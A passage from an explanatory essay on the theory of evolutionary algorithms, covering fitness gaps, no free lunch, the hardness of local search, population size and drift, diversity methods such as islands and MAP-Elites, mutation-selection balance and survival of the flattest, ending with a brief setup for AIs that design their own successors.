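| 10 bits | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 15 bits | 2.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ |

Parallel evaluation makes the five-bit gap easy to cross, but the ten-bit gap remains out of reach. Each extra bit multiplies the wait by about 100, so crossing one more bit in the same time takes about 100 times as much hardware. Keeping more parents doesn't reduce the total work much. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that standard mutation-only algorithms need at least on the order of nᵏ evaluations to cross a gap of k bits, however many parents and offspring they have.

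### No free lunch

The trap suggests that a method that is fast on one landscape may do worse on another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this in 1997, called the no free lunch theorem. According to the summary in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Wilke, 2014), all search algorithms perform equally poorly when averaged over all possible fitness landscapes.

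The average gives equal weight to every way of assigning scores to candidates, and counts only evaluations of new candidates. For example, four-bit strings with whole-number scores from 0 to 5 have 6¹⁶ possible landscapes, about 2.8 trillion. Suppose a search has found that 1110 scores 3 and 1111 scores 4. Among the landscapes that agree with those two scores, 0000 scores 5 in exactly one sixth, 4 in another sixth, and so on. The same is true of every other untested string. The scores so far therefore don't help the search choose which string to test next, and breeding from the fitter string is on average no better than picking untested strings at random.

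But hardly any of these landscapes resemble a fitness measure someone might use. If 100-bit strings are scored only pass or fail, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ possible landscapes. Programs of up to one megabyte can compute fewer than 2 to the power of 8,000,001 of them. The rest are essentially huge tables of random numbers, and they dominate the average.

Wilke gives the usual reply for biology, that biological landscapes tend to be smooth enough for evolution to climb. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* makes the related point that if an optimisation problem has a short description, so does its optimum, because "the best solution to this problem" is a description of the optimum.

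This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to real problems, but it doesn't show that evolution solves them quickly. A problem with a short description can still take an enormous amount of computation to solve, and the gap and the trap are both one-line formulas. Even within one family of structured problems, the faster algorithm can vary. In a comparison by He and colleagues, neither of two evolutionary algorithms was consistently faster on the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. One algorithm applied rules that depend on whether a selection is within the limit, and the other repaired overweight selections.

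### When even a local optimum is out of reach

In the failures described so far, evolution reaches a local optimum easily and then gets stuck. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) describe a less familiar failure, in which the search takes exponentially long to reach any local optimum, even if there is only one. Time is exponential in n if it grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some constant c greater than one. It is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible.

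The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* summarises a 2019 paper in the journal *Genetics* in which Artem Kaznatcheev applied this idea to biology. He argued that interactions between genes can create fitness landscapes on which no evolutionary dynamic can find a local peak in polynomial time. Populations on these landscapes keep improving without reaching a peak, which he thinks could help explain why evolution continues to innovate.

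*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) sets out the argument for the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes. The argument rests on an assumption from complexity theory. In the model, a candidate has n bits. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and the values of K other bits, and total fitness is the sum of these contributions.

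- With K = 0 the bits are independent, as in OneMax, and any uphill path reaches the top in at most n steps.
- With K = 1 a polynomial-time algorithm can find even the global optimum.
- With K = 2 or more, finding a local optimum is "PLS-complete".

Polynomial local search (PLS) is the class of problems in which one can quickly produce a first candidate, compute any candidate's fitness, and either find a better candidate or confirm that the current one is a local optimum. Each step is quick, but the search may take exponentially many. A PLS-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

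If they are right, no evolutionary process can reach a local optimum in polynomial time on every landscape with K = 2. This includes processes with large populations, recombination or rules nobody has thought of yet, as long as the total computation is polynomial. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) notes that when an algorithm can only submit candidates and see their scores, finding a local peak on general landscapes is not possible in polynomial time. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

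Kaznatcheev also has results that need no assumption. They apply to searches that change one bit at a time and accept only improvements. On some landscapes with K = 2, every uphill path from certain starting points has at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c > 0. Other landscapes have a single peak that can be reached from every string in at most n uphill steps, but a search that picks at random among the available improvements will almost certainly take a far longer route. These results don't strictly cover the (1+1) algorithm, which sometimes flips several bits at once.

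A landscape can be hard to climb even when the underlying problem is easy. Kaznatcheev and Volgering chained together units of eight bits, with few interactions between the units, and proved that from one starting string every uphill path is exponentially long. When interactions are this sparse, algorithms that use the pattern of interactions directly instead of climbing can find the global optimum in polynomial time. Some patterns also let climbers succeed efficiently. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter for efficient local search* (2026) studies landscapes in which every interaction involves at least one of a small set of k bits, and identifies k as a measure of when local search is efficient.

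These results come from worst-case analysis, so they show that hard landscapes exist but not how common they are. Kaznatcheev chose the worst case because he saw no sound basis for assuming any particular distribution of landscapes. Measurements couldn't establish how common hard landscapes were when he wrote, because the largest landscape biologists had mapped completely had six positions. For an evolved AI, the results mean that slow improvement late in a run isn't evidence that the run is close to any peak.

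*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* applies similar reasoning to the evolution of minds. Several theories hold that people cope with hard decisions because evolution gave them efficient mental shortcuts that suit their environment. The paper proves that, under three such theories, no algorithm can reliably find suitable shortcuts with polynomial resources. The proof treats evolution as a randomised process, so the result holds even if evolution isn't orderly or goal-directed. Evolving a mind with general problem-solving abilities is tractable by the paper's standard, but that mind then has to do the hard computation itself whenever it makes a decision.

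### Starting close to the target

Selection can also fail when the available variants are all equally fit. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, ask how long evolution needs to discover a new biological function. In their basic model, a genetic sequence performs the function if it differs from an ideal sequence in no more than a certain fraction of positions, and all other sequences are equally fit.

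DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the ideal one in about three quarters of its positions. Random mutation keeps pushing the population back towards that level of mismatch. If a sequence must have fewer mismatches than this to work, the expected time to find one grows exponentially with sequence length, even for a search that starts only a few steps from the target. If searches start far away and each takes exponential time, running a polynomial number of them independently in parallel is still unlikely to succeed within polynomial time.

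A steady supply of new starting points close to the target does help. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and suggest gene duplication as one mechanism. For example, suppose a sequence of 1,000 letters is two mutations away from a target it must match exactly. There are 3,000 possible single mutations. The first has to correct one of the two wrong letters (2 chances in 3,000), and the second has to correct the other (1 in 3,000), so about one attempt in 4.5 million goes straight to the target. Most of the others drift away permanently. But if the process keeps producing new copies of the starting sequence, a polynomial number of attempts is enough.

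Wilke accepts the mathematics but thinks the conclusion is close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds when the landscape allows it. Regeneration depends on the target happening to be near where new sequences come from. He adds that people can build models with almost any search time, so which model fits nature is an empirical question. He also says that experiments and simulations have produced sophisticated new functions within a few thousand generations.

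I think the idea is more useful to engineers than to biologists, because engineers can choose their starting points. A team that has already evolved a program for a similar task can keep branching from it. The team still needs some reason to think the program is close to a solution, because a flat landscape doesn't show how close it is.

### Crossover and informed mutation

The simplest way to shorten the wait at a gap is to raise the mutation rate. If each bit flips with probability 10/100 instead of 1/100, the expected wait at the ten-bit gap falls from 2.5 × 10²⁰ to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ evaluations. Developers rarely know how wide the gap is, so *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) proposes drawing each mutation's strength from a distribution that occasionally gives very large changes. This takes longer than the best fixed rate, by a factor that depends mainly on a modest power of the gap width.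 However, *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) notes that the time for any fixed width k still grows at least like nᵏ.

Crossover can do much better than mutation alone if the parents are different enough. Suppose two parents have 90 ones each and no zeros in the same place. If the child takes each bit from either parent at random, it gets a one at all twenty positions where they differ with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. But parents in an evolving population are usually close relatives. If they share nine of their ten zeros, crossover can fix only the tenth, and mutation has to flip the other nine together. The expected wait is then about 10¹⁹ evaluations, only 25 times shorter than with mutation alone.

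*The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) collects the proven results for crossing a fitness gap of width k with strings of length n. One algorithm with crossover needs on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ log n evaluations. A more specialised one needs roughly the square root of nᵏ with well-chosen settings. A hybrid of local search and majority voting among parents needs time proportional to n for gaps up to about log n. On gap landscapes, the specialised algorithms gain more than a factor proportional to sequence length, which Chatterjee and colleagues state is the most that recombination can speed up discovery, so that limit can't hold in general. Even the square root of nᵏ is exponential if the gap widens in proportion to the string length.

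A language model can also shorten the wait by proposing sensible changes. Suppose a program uses a slow sorting method, and a faster one would raise its score. Random edits would have to pass through many versions that don't run before reaching the faster method. That method appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model can write the whole routine at once. If one call in ten succeeds, the expected wait is ten calls.

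*Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) therefore treats these edits as learned proposals rather than blind mutations. It also stresses that every call to a language model takes substantial computation, whereas classical mutation takes so little that a genetic algorithm can run millions of evaluations. If a call takes as much computation as a million random mutations and their evaluations, it is worth making only if it is over a million times more likely to succeed than a single random mutation. The paper examines how to divide a fixed number of calls between writing candidates from scratch, editing one candidate and combining several.

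The drawback of using a language model to mutate programs is that its mutations can be repetitive, as Gurkan and colleagues observed. If the best program is unlike anything in the model's training data, the model's mutations could take longer to find it than random ones.

Language models can also work on the search algorithm itself. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), language models propose evolutionary algorithms and prove bounds on their running times in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The benchmarks include OneMax and the gap landscape, with the optimum moved to a hidden string so that an algorithm can't succeed by printing all ones. The model isn't given the width of the gap, and its proof has to work for every fixed width.

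None of these methods removes the worst case. Suppose one randomly chosen 100-bit string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Until a search finds that string, each test only rules out the string tested. Any method must therefore test about half of all strings on average, or 6 × 10²⁹, whether it uses crossover, a language model or both. A language model that can read the evaluator's source code might find the answer there. But if PLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, the model and the search together can't reach even a local optimum in polynomial time on some landscapes, even when the landscape has a short description that the model can read in full.

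## Does a larger population help?

A larger population does little on the hardest landscapes. On the gap landscape, for example, extra parents barely reduced the total work. On milder landscapes, a larger population makes the outcome depend less on luck, which usually helps, but not always.

### Genetic drift

Suppose a population has 100 members. At each step, one member leaves a copy, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and a random member dies. Biologists call this the Moran process. Now one member's fitness rises from 1.00 to 1.01 through a mutation. It is barely more likely than its rivals to leave a copy, so the size of its lineage wanders up and down mostly by chance. This wandering is genetic drift. It ends when the lineage dies out or fills the whole population, in which case biologists say that the mutation has fixed. For a mutant with r times the fitness of the other members,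 the probability of fixing is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

In a population of N = 100, a mutant with a 1% fitness advantage (r = 1.01) has a 1.57% chance of spreading to the whole population, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. The opposite mutation, from a fitness of 1.01 to 1.00, does so 0.59% of the time. So chance often overrides a 1% fitness difference.

In a population of 1,000, the better mutant takes over 0.99% of the time and the worse one about once in two million attempts. The larger population helps because bad mutations almost never take over, but it still loses about 99 out of 100 good mutations of this size.

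Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, used an analogy with thermodynamics to derive the long-run probability of finding a population at a given genotype. When mutations are rare, this probability is proportional to the genotype's fitness raised to a power that grows with population size. In the Moran process, the power is N − 1, where N is the population size.

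Two genotypes are enough to show where this power comes from. In the long run, the population switches from the worse genotype to the better one as often as it switches back. If mutation is equally common in both directions, the times it spends at the two genotypes are therefore in the same ratio as their fixation probabilities, which simplifies to rᴺ⁻¹. For a longer chain of mutations, the ratios multiply and the fitnesses of the intermediate genotypes cancel out. The times spent on two peaks of fitness 1.00 and 1.01 are therefore in the ratio 1 to 1.01ᴺ⁻¹, however deep the valley between them. Of its time on the two peaks, the population spends about 73% on the higher one when N = 100 and 99.995% when N = 1,000.

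The exact figures depend on the model. According to *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, the power is proportional to population size, and the constant of proportionality is 1, 2 or 4 depending on the type of reproduction and the number of copies of each gene. A constant of 2 would raise the 73% to 88%.

Even when selection strongly favors the best genotype over each alternative, a population can spend little time on it if the alternatives are numerous. If a million genotypes have fitness 1.00 and just one has 1.01, a population of 1,000 spends only 2% of its time on the best one, and a population of about 1,850 spends 99%. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* accounts for the number of alternatives with "sequence entropy", the logarithm of the number of sequences that produce the same trait.

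Biased mutation has a similar effect. According to *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*, the probability of a state also includes a factor for how often mutation alone would produce it. Suppose mutation leads from the higher peak to the lower one three times as often as the reverse. The population of 100 is now on the higher peak 47% of the time, while the population of 1,000 is still there over 99.98% of the time. If a language model writes the mutations, a small population may therefore reflect the model's biases more than the fitness measure.

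The formula assumes that each new mutation either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next one arises (*Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*). Evolutionary algorithms usually mutate most of their offspring, so the formula can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. When mutation is frequent, a candidate's success also depends on how well it tolerates further mutations. An algorithm that stores its best candidate can't lose it through drift, but drift still affects which part of the landscape the population searches, and so what it finds next.

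### How long it takes to cross a valley

The long-run formula doesn't show how long the long run is. To get from the lower peak to the higher one, a population has to cross a fitness valley, a stretch of worse candidates. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) analyses two ways of doing this without crossover.

In a small population, the harmful first mutation can fix by drift, and the second then arises in a population that already carries the first. In a large population, the first mutation almost never fixes, but small lineages with it keep appearing and dying out, and eventually one of them acquires the second mutation before it disappears. Crossing the fitness valley this way is called stochastic tunnelling.

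Take a valley that requires two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in 100,000. The intermediate is 1% less fit than the starting point, and the double mutant is 10% fitter. Formulas that Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, apply to this problem give approximately these waiting times:

| Population | Generations to cross | Total births |
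|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210,000 | 2 million |
| 100 | 350,000 | 35 million |
| 300 | 1.4 million | 410 million |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 million |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 500 million |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 million |

The population of 300 is the slowest, because it is too large for the harmful mutation to fix easily and too small to produce many double mutants. Above about 1,000, the number of generations falls in proportion to population size, but the total number of births stays the same. A developer who can evaluate the whole population in parallel therefore gets the answer sooner but doesn't save any computation.

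The population of ten needs by far the fewest births, but it can't retain small improvements. With the two peaks of 1.00 and 1.01, it would spend only 52% of its time on the higher one.

Valleys are much easier to cross if the intermediates are no worse than the starting point. Weissman and colleagues explain this by the chance that a neutral lineage lasts long enough to produce a successful double mutant. A neutral lineage survives for T generations with probability of about 1/T, and if it does, it has about T members by then. Over its lifetime it has had about T² births, each of which could produce the second mutation. If that mutation has rate μ and the double mutant's advantage is s, each birth starts a successful lineage with probability of about μs. The neutral lineage therefore needs about 1/(μs) births, which means lasting for about 1/√(μs) generations, and it does so with probability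 of about √(μs). With the numbers above (μ = 0.00001 and s = 0.1), about one first mutation in 1,000 leads to a successful double mutant.

For wider plateaus, the same argument gives odds of about one in 10,000 for three mutations and one in 30,000 for four. The odds get worse surprisingly slowly. In a population of 100,000, they mean waits of about 10,000 and 30,000 generations. The population must be large enough that the lucky lineages remain a small part of it, so the minimum size rises with the width of the plateau. An algorithm that immediately rejects every worse child can't cross a true valley this way, which is why the ten-bit gap took so long.

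### When a larger population does worse

Without crossover, beneficial mutations in different members can't combine, so their lineages compete and all but one eventually die out. Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski analysed this competition, called clonal interference, in 1998. It becomes common when the population is large enough for a second beneficial mutation to arise before the first has spread to every member. On a smooth landscape, clonal interference only wastes some of the extra mutations that a large population produces, but on a rugged one it can lead the population to a peak that isn't the highest.

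Jain, Krug and Park (2010), in *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes*, show how with strings of three bits. With numbers chosen to fit their landscape, fitness could be:

- 1.00 for 000, where the population starts
- 1.10 for 001 and 010
- 1.25 for 100
- 1.21 for any string with two ones
- 1.33 for 111

The string 100 offers the largest immediate gain, but it is a local optimum. The other two first steps lead uphill all the way to 111.

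In a small population, mutations arrive one at a time, and the first mutant to survive drift takes over. The mutant 100 does so a little over half the time. In a large population, all three mutants are present at once, and 100 outgrows the other two. In simulations by Jain and colleagues, 11 of 20 populations of size 1,000 got stuck at the local optimum, compared with 19 of 20 populations of size 10,000. The larger populations improved faster at first, but fell behind on average after about 2,000 generations. They regained the lead only after 100,000 generations or more, because large populations more often produce the double mutants needed to escape the local optimum.

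An experiment that Daniel Rozen and colleagues published in 2008 prompted the theory. They grew *E. coli* bacteria in a complex mixture of nutrients, in populations of either half a million or 25 million. After 500 generations, some of the small populations had reached higher fitness than the large ones. Those that ended up fittest had often improved slowly at first. This fits the explanation of Jain and colleagues, but that explanation remains an inference because nobody has mapped the bacteria's fitness landscape. Jain and colleagues suggest testing it with populations of more than about a billion, which should escape their local peaks within roughly 1,000 generations.

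Jain and colleagues also simulated random three-bit landscapes. On average, the larger populations were ahead at every point in time. But when the best string differed from the starting string at every bit, a smaller population had a temporary advantage on 20% to 30% of landscapes. Without that restriction, the proportion was about half as large. On landscapes with 20 bits, populations of ten million or more could easily escape from peaks that required a double mutation, but some then got stuck at peaks that required a triple mutation to escape.

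Ochs and Desai found a different pattern in a model where a population can either take an immediate gain or cross a valley to a higher peak. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the immediate gain, while smaller and larger ones crossed the valley more often. This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who find that an infinite population is certain to go to the local optimum. The results differ mainly because Jain and colleagues record which mutant becomes the most common first, while Ochs and Desai record which one finally takes over. A huge population may move quickly to the nearer peak, but it already contains some members with the better combination, and their descendants can still take over.

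The worst case for large populations comes from computer science. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, study a problem called TrapZeros. For strings of 100 bits, the scores are roughly as follows:

- A string that starts with 00 scores 200 plus its number of leading zeros.
- A string that starts with 11 scores only 100 plus its number of leading ones, unless it has at least 23 leading ones. In that case it scores 300 plus that number.
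- A string that starts with 01 or 10 scores 0 or 1.

The best string is all ones, but strings that start with 11 score poorly until they have 23 ones in a row. Suppose a population starts with 100 random strings, and each generation keeps the best 100 of the parents and their mutated copies. About 25 of the first strings start with 00. They outscore almost everything else and roughly double in number every generation, so within two or three generations they replace every string that starts with 11. The population then evolves to all zeros, and it can escape only if a mutation flips 23 particular bits at once.

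With a single parent, the population contains no other string that could outcompete one starting with 11. About half of all runs start with such a string or soon reach one. These runs then need about 1,200 evaluations to collect 23 leading ones, and the chance that a mutation changes the 11 to 00 in that time is only about 11%. A run with one parent therefore succeeds about 44% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that a larger population can make the optimum harder to find, for one artificial problem and an algorithm without crossover. When the population is at least on the order of n/ln n, the chance of finding the optimum in polynomial time is smaller than one over any polynomial. With one parent, or a population on the order of ln n, the chance is large enough that a polynomial number of independent runs can be expected to succeed. They suggest that crossover or larger mutations could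 help a trapped population escape.

### The Kempner Institute simulations

Experiments at Harvard's Kempner Institute favour large populations, although they measure something different. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated grid worlds in which agents eat, drink, reproduce and die. A small neural network controls each agent, and a child inherits its parent's weights with random noise added. An agent leaves descendants only by gathering enough resources to reproduce, and there is no fitness score.

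In one set of worlds, water lies on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that wander inland often fail to find their way back and die, and the material in their bodies builds up on land. As a result, the water can support fewer and fewer agents. The population can recover if some agents evolve to walk inland, eat and return, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They ran four simulations at each size with agents that could sense compass directions:

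| World (cells) | Starting population | Runs with mining | Runs that went extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Four runs per size is very few, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 runs at two of the sizes, with and without the compass. Populations went extinct at about 25 times the rate in the 128 × 128 worlds as in the 512 × 512 worlds, and mining appeared about six times as fast in the larger worlds. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a larger population produces more mutations and is less likely to fall to zero by chance. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, similarly says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that a larger population has more time to recover from an early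 accident.

However, the compass increased the mining rate about 35-fold, far more than the larger world did. A population can't evolve to use information its members don't receive.

The main comparisons also can't separate the effect of population from that of space, because the starting population grew in proportion to the area. Space may matter by itself, since a large world can hold several local populations, and one can fail while the others continue. In one of the largest worlds, agents cleared the beach, material built up again at its two ends, and separate groups then evolved mining again there.

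Larger worlds didn't always make the runs more alike. In another experiment, where agents with vision lived in open water, average populations in the four runs were within about 2% of each other at 512 × 512, compared with 8% at 128 × 128. At 1024 × 1024 the range was 11%, because agents in one run moved more and ate less than those in the other three. Since there is no score, a stable population could still be living in a way that is far from the best for its world.

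### Variety

A large population helps to find distant peaks only if it keeps candidates that differ from the current leaders. Extra copies in an evolution strategy don't add this variety, because they are all samples around a single central model. They make the direction of each step more accurate, but an accurate step can still lead toward a lower peak. The random error in the direction shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so 100 times as many copies give a tenth of the error.

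The simplest way to preserve variety is to divide the population into islands, as many program-evolution systems do. On TrapZeros, 100 islands with one string each use the same number of evaluations per generation as one population of 100. Each island succeeds about 44% of the time, so the chance that all of them fail is below 10⁻²⁴.

Most island systems also let some candidates migrate, and the timing matters. If a string starting with 00 arrives on an island where strings starting with 11 are still accumulating ones, the new string scores higher and takes over. If migration begins only after some island has reached 23 leading ones, that island's strings outscore those everywhere else and spread the solution. Islands are therefore most useful when good strategies score poorly at first. However, they repeat work. On an easy problem such as OneMax, 100 isolated runs use about 100 times as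 many evaluations as a single run to find the same answer.

Novelty search goes further and stops selecting for the fitness measure altogether. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley describe it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). The algorithm represents each candidate's behaviour as a few numbers, such as where a robot ends up in a maze. It scores the candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.

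Suppose robots are evolving to solve a maze whose exit is just behind a wall at the end of a blind alley, and the real route first leads away from the exit. If the fitness measure is closeness to the exit, selection fills the alley with robots and removes any that start along the real route. Novelty search instead favors robots that reach new places, so robots that end up in the alley stop scoring well once a few others have been there. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search worked better than selecting for closeness in mazes of this kind.

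Novelty search works best when there are few enough distinct behaviours to explore and when reaching a new one usually requires some competence. In an open field, however, a robot can keep finding new places by walking further away from the exit. Novelty search also does not refine a good strategy after finding it, so developers have to record fitness separately and may need an ordinary search to improve the strategy.

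MAP-Elites combines variety with selection for fitness. Developers choose a few features of behaviour and divide their possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell stores the fittest candidate found so far with those features. The algorithm mutates a stored candidate and keeps the child if the cell matching its features is empty or the child is fitter than the occupant. For the delivery robot, the features could be walking speed and how much the body shakes. The careful controller would then keep its place in a cell for slow, steady walking, even though the lunging and shuffling controllers cover more ground.

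On TrapZeros, a grid based on the first two bits has four cells. The best string that starts with 11 keeps its own cell, so no string that starts with 00 can replace it. A single parent that avoids the trap needs about 8,500 evaluations to reach all ones. MAP-Elites uses about a quarter of its evaluations to mutate the string in the 11 cell, so it needs about 34,000, but it doesn't depend on avoiding the trap.

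This works so well only because the first two bits happen to distinguish the trap from the solution. A grid based on the last two bits would not protect strings that start with 11. Developers seldom know in advance which features matter, and they can't include every plausible one. With ten values per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million, and the algorithm needs at least one evaluation to fill each cell before it can improve that cell's contents.

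## Does selection favour the highest score or the lineage that keeps its score?

When offspring often turn out worse than their parents, selection favours the lineage that keeps its score. A high-scoring candidate whose offspring mostly fail can lose to a lower-scoring one whose offspring nearly all work. A larger population doesn't remove this effect. Elitism protects the best candidate found so far, but the rest of the population may still gather and search in a different part of the landscape.

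### How the average score changes

Suppose that candidates leave offspring in proportion to their fitness. Let xₙ be the share of the population that belongs to type n, fₙ the fitness of that type, and f̄ the mean fitness, Σ xₙfₙ. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the share of type n in the next generation is xₙfₙ/f̄, so the new mean fitness is Σ xₙfₙ²/f̄. Subtracting the old mean gives

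change in f̄ = (Σ xₙfₙ² − f̄²)/f̄ = Var(f)/f̄

This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. A variance can't be negative, so without mutation the mean never falls. It stops rising when every member has the highest fitness present at the start. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether evolution can find anything better than the best member of the first generation.

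With mutation, the offspring of type n have some other mean fitness, f′ₙ, and a second term appears:

change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + Σ (xₙfₙ/f̄)(f′ₙ − fₙ)

This is the Price equation applied to fitness. The second term is usually negative, because most random changes to something that works make it worse. The general equation, which covers any trait, replaces the first term with the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, so a trait that merely accompanies high fitness also tends to spread.

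For example, suppose half the population has fitness 2 and half has fitness 1. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so selection alone raises the mean by 0.25/1.5, or 0.167. If 30% of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the less fit type, mutation lowers the mean by ⅔ × 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, because two thirds of all offspring have a fitter parent. The mean therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.467, even though the fitter type left twice as many offspring per member.

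### Where the population settles

In this example the mean falls to 1.4 and stays there, with 40% of the population belonging to the fitter type. Each fitter member leaves 1.4 offspring of its own type and 0.6 of the other, and each less fit member leaves one offspring of its own type. Every 100 members therefore leave 56 offspring of the fitter type and 84 of the other, which is the same 40% to 60% split. Selection raises the fitter type's share as fast as mutation lowers it, a state called mutation-selection balance.

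The same calculation works for any finite number of types. A matrix lists the number of type-i offspring per type-j parent, and multiplying the population by this matrix gives the next generation. A mixture whose proportions stay the same after the multiplication is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which it grows is the eigenvalue. Harris explains that if one eigenvalue is larger than all the others, the population ends up at the corresponding mixture. The population therefore converges, in that its proportions stop changing, but it converges on a mixture of variants and not on the best type.

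If 60% of the fitter type's offspring mutate instead of 30%, each fitter member leaves only 0.8 offspring of its own type, compared with 1 for each less fit member, and the fitter type dies out. The turning point, here 50%, is called the error threshold. In *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) show in a simplified model that this threshold is the point at which mutants and the original type grow equally fast. They compare crossing it to a more robust species outcompeting a faster-replicating one.

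### Survival of the flattest

On a landscape with two peaks, the population can therefore prefer the lower one. A candidate on a narrow peak loses most of its offspring to the surrounding lowlands, while a candidate on a broad peak can mutate without losing much. Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve. Let d be the number of dimensions in which a candidate can vary, σ the typical size of a mutation in each dimension, s the width of the peak, and ν = σ²/s². A population on the peak grows in each generation by the factor

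λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

The first factor, f_max, is the height of the peak, and the second is the penalty for mutation. Take one peak of height 2 with ν = 0.01, and another of height 1 with ν = 0.0001, which makes it ten times as wide:

| Dimensions | Tall, narrow peak | Low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

Each added dimension reduces the tall peak's growth factor by about 5% and the broad peak's by about 0.5%. The tall peak wins in up to 15 dimensions, and the broad peak wins in 16 or more. Only the relative growth factors matter, because a fixed amount of hardware keeps the total population constant.

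Adding members can't reverse the result, because the formula already treats the population as unlimited, but smaller mutations can. If the developers cut σ to a tenth of its size, the two peaks in 100 dimensions grow by 1.21 and 0.95, the same as in ten. However, smaller mutations also slow the search and make wide valleys harder to cross. The developers could also use better mutations. A language model that rarely breaks a program when editing it makes the peak under that program flatter, because fewer of the program's neighbours fail.

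*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* describes a 2001 test of the idea with computer programs that copy themselves. Each of 40 ancestors founded two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the low-mutation population produced a dominant program that copied itself over 1.5 times as fast as the dominant program in the other population. When the researchers had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower program won in every pair once the mutation rate was high enough. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* interprets this result as a sign that adapting to a high mutation rate produces programs that are less fit but very robust.

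Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same reversal in a living system. They let two populations of a virus, A and B, adapt to the same cells for about 100 generations. Population A then contained the fittest individual viruses but also a long tail of unfit ones, while those in B clustered around the middle. A won in direct competition, with B at a log relative fitness of −0.114. B won when the researchers added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical also shifted the competition towards B.

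To check the explanation, Sanjuán and colleagues bred 24 lines from each population through repeated bottlenecks, which left selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. On a scale where 1 is lethal, they estimated the average harm from a harmful mutation at 0.443 in A and only 0.061 in B. The rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly between the two. B still carried more of the extra mutations than A after treatment, so it had not simply kept them out. The experiment is good evidence that the effect is real, but it compared only one pair of populations, so it can't show how common the effect is.

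A population on a flat peak needs a high mutation rate to beat one on a steep peak. In simulations from *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks competed with populations on flat ones that had similar overall replication rates. The steep-peak populations won every contest except one, in which the mutation rate was very close to their error threshold. Population size also matters somewhat. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* defines this rate as the one above which a population can't stay on its fitter peak, and Sanjuán and colleagues note that robustness matters more in small populations, where harmful mutations build up by chance.

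Neural networks can also move towards flat regions. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks copied themselves with frequent errors, and over time the proportion of lethal mutations fell while the proportion of neutral or slightly harmful ones rose. Wilke and Adami (2003) point out that a population can raise its average fitness this way while its individual members replicate more slowly.

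A robust strategy may be more useful to developers than one that scores slightly higher but stops working after a small change.

### AIs that design their own successors

Harris replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs, because random mutation poorly describes an AI that writes the next version of itself. Each program m designs successor n with a probability Qₙₘ, which depends only on how program m runs. Humans don't control these probabilities, but they control computing power. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give to its descendants, whether they decide by a benchmark, by conversation or in some other way.

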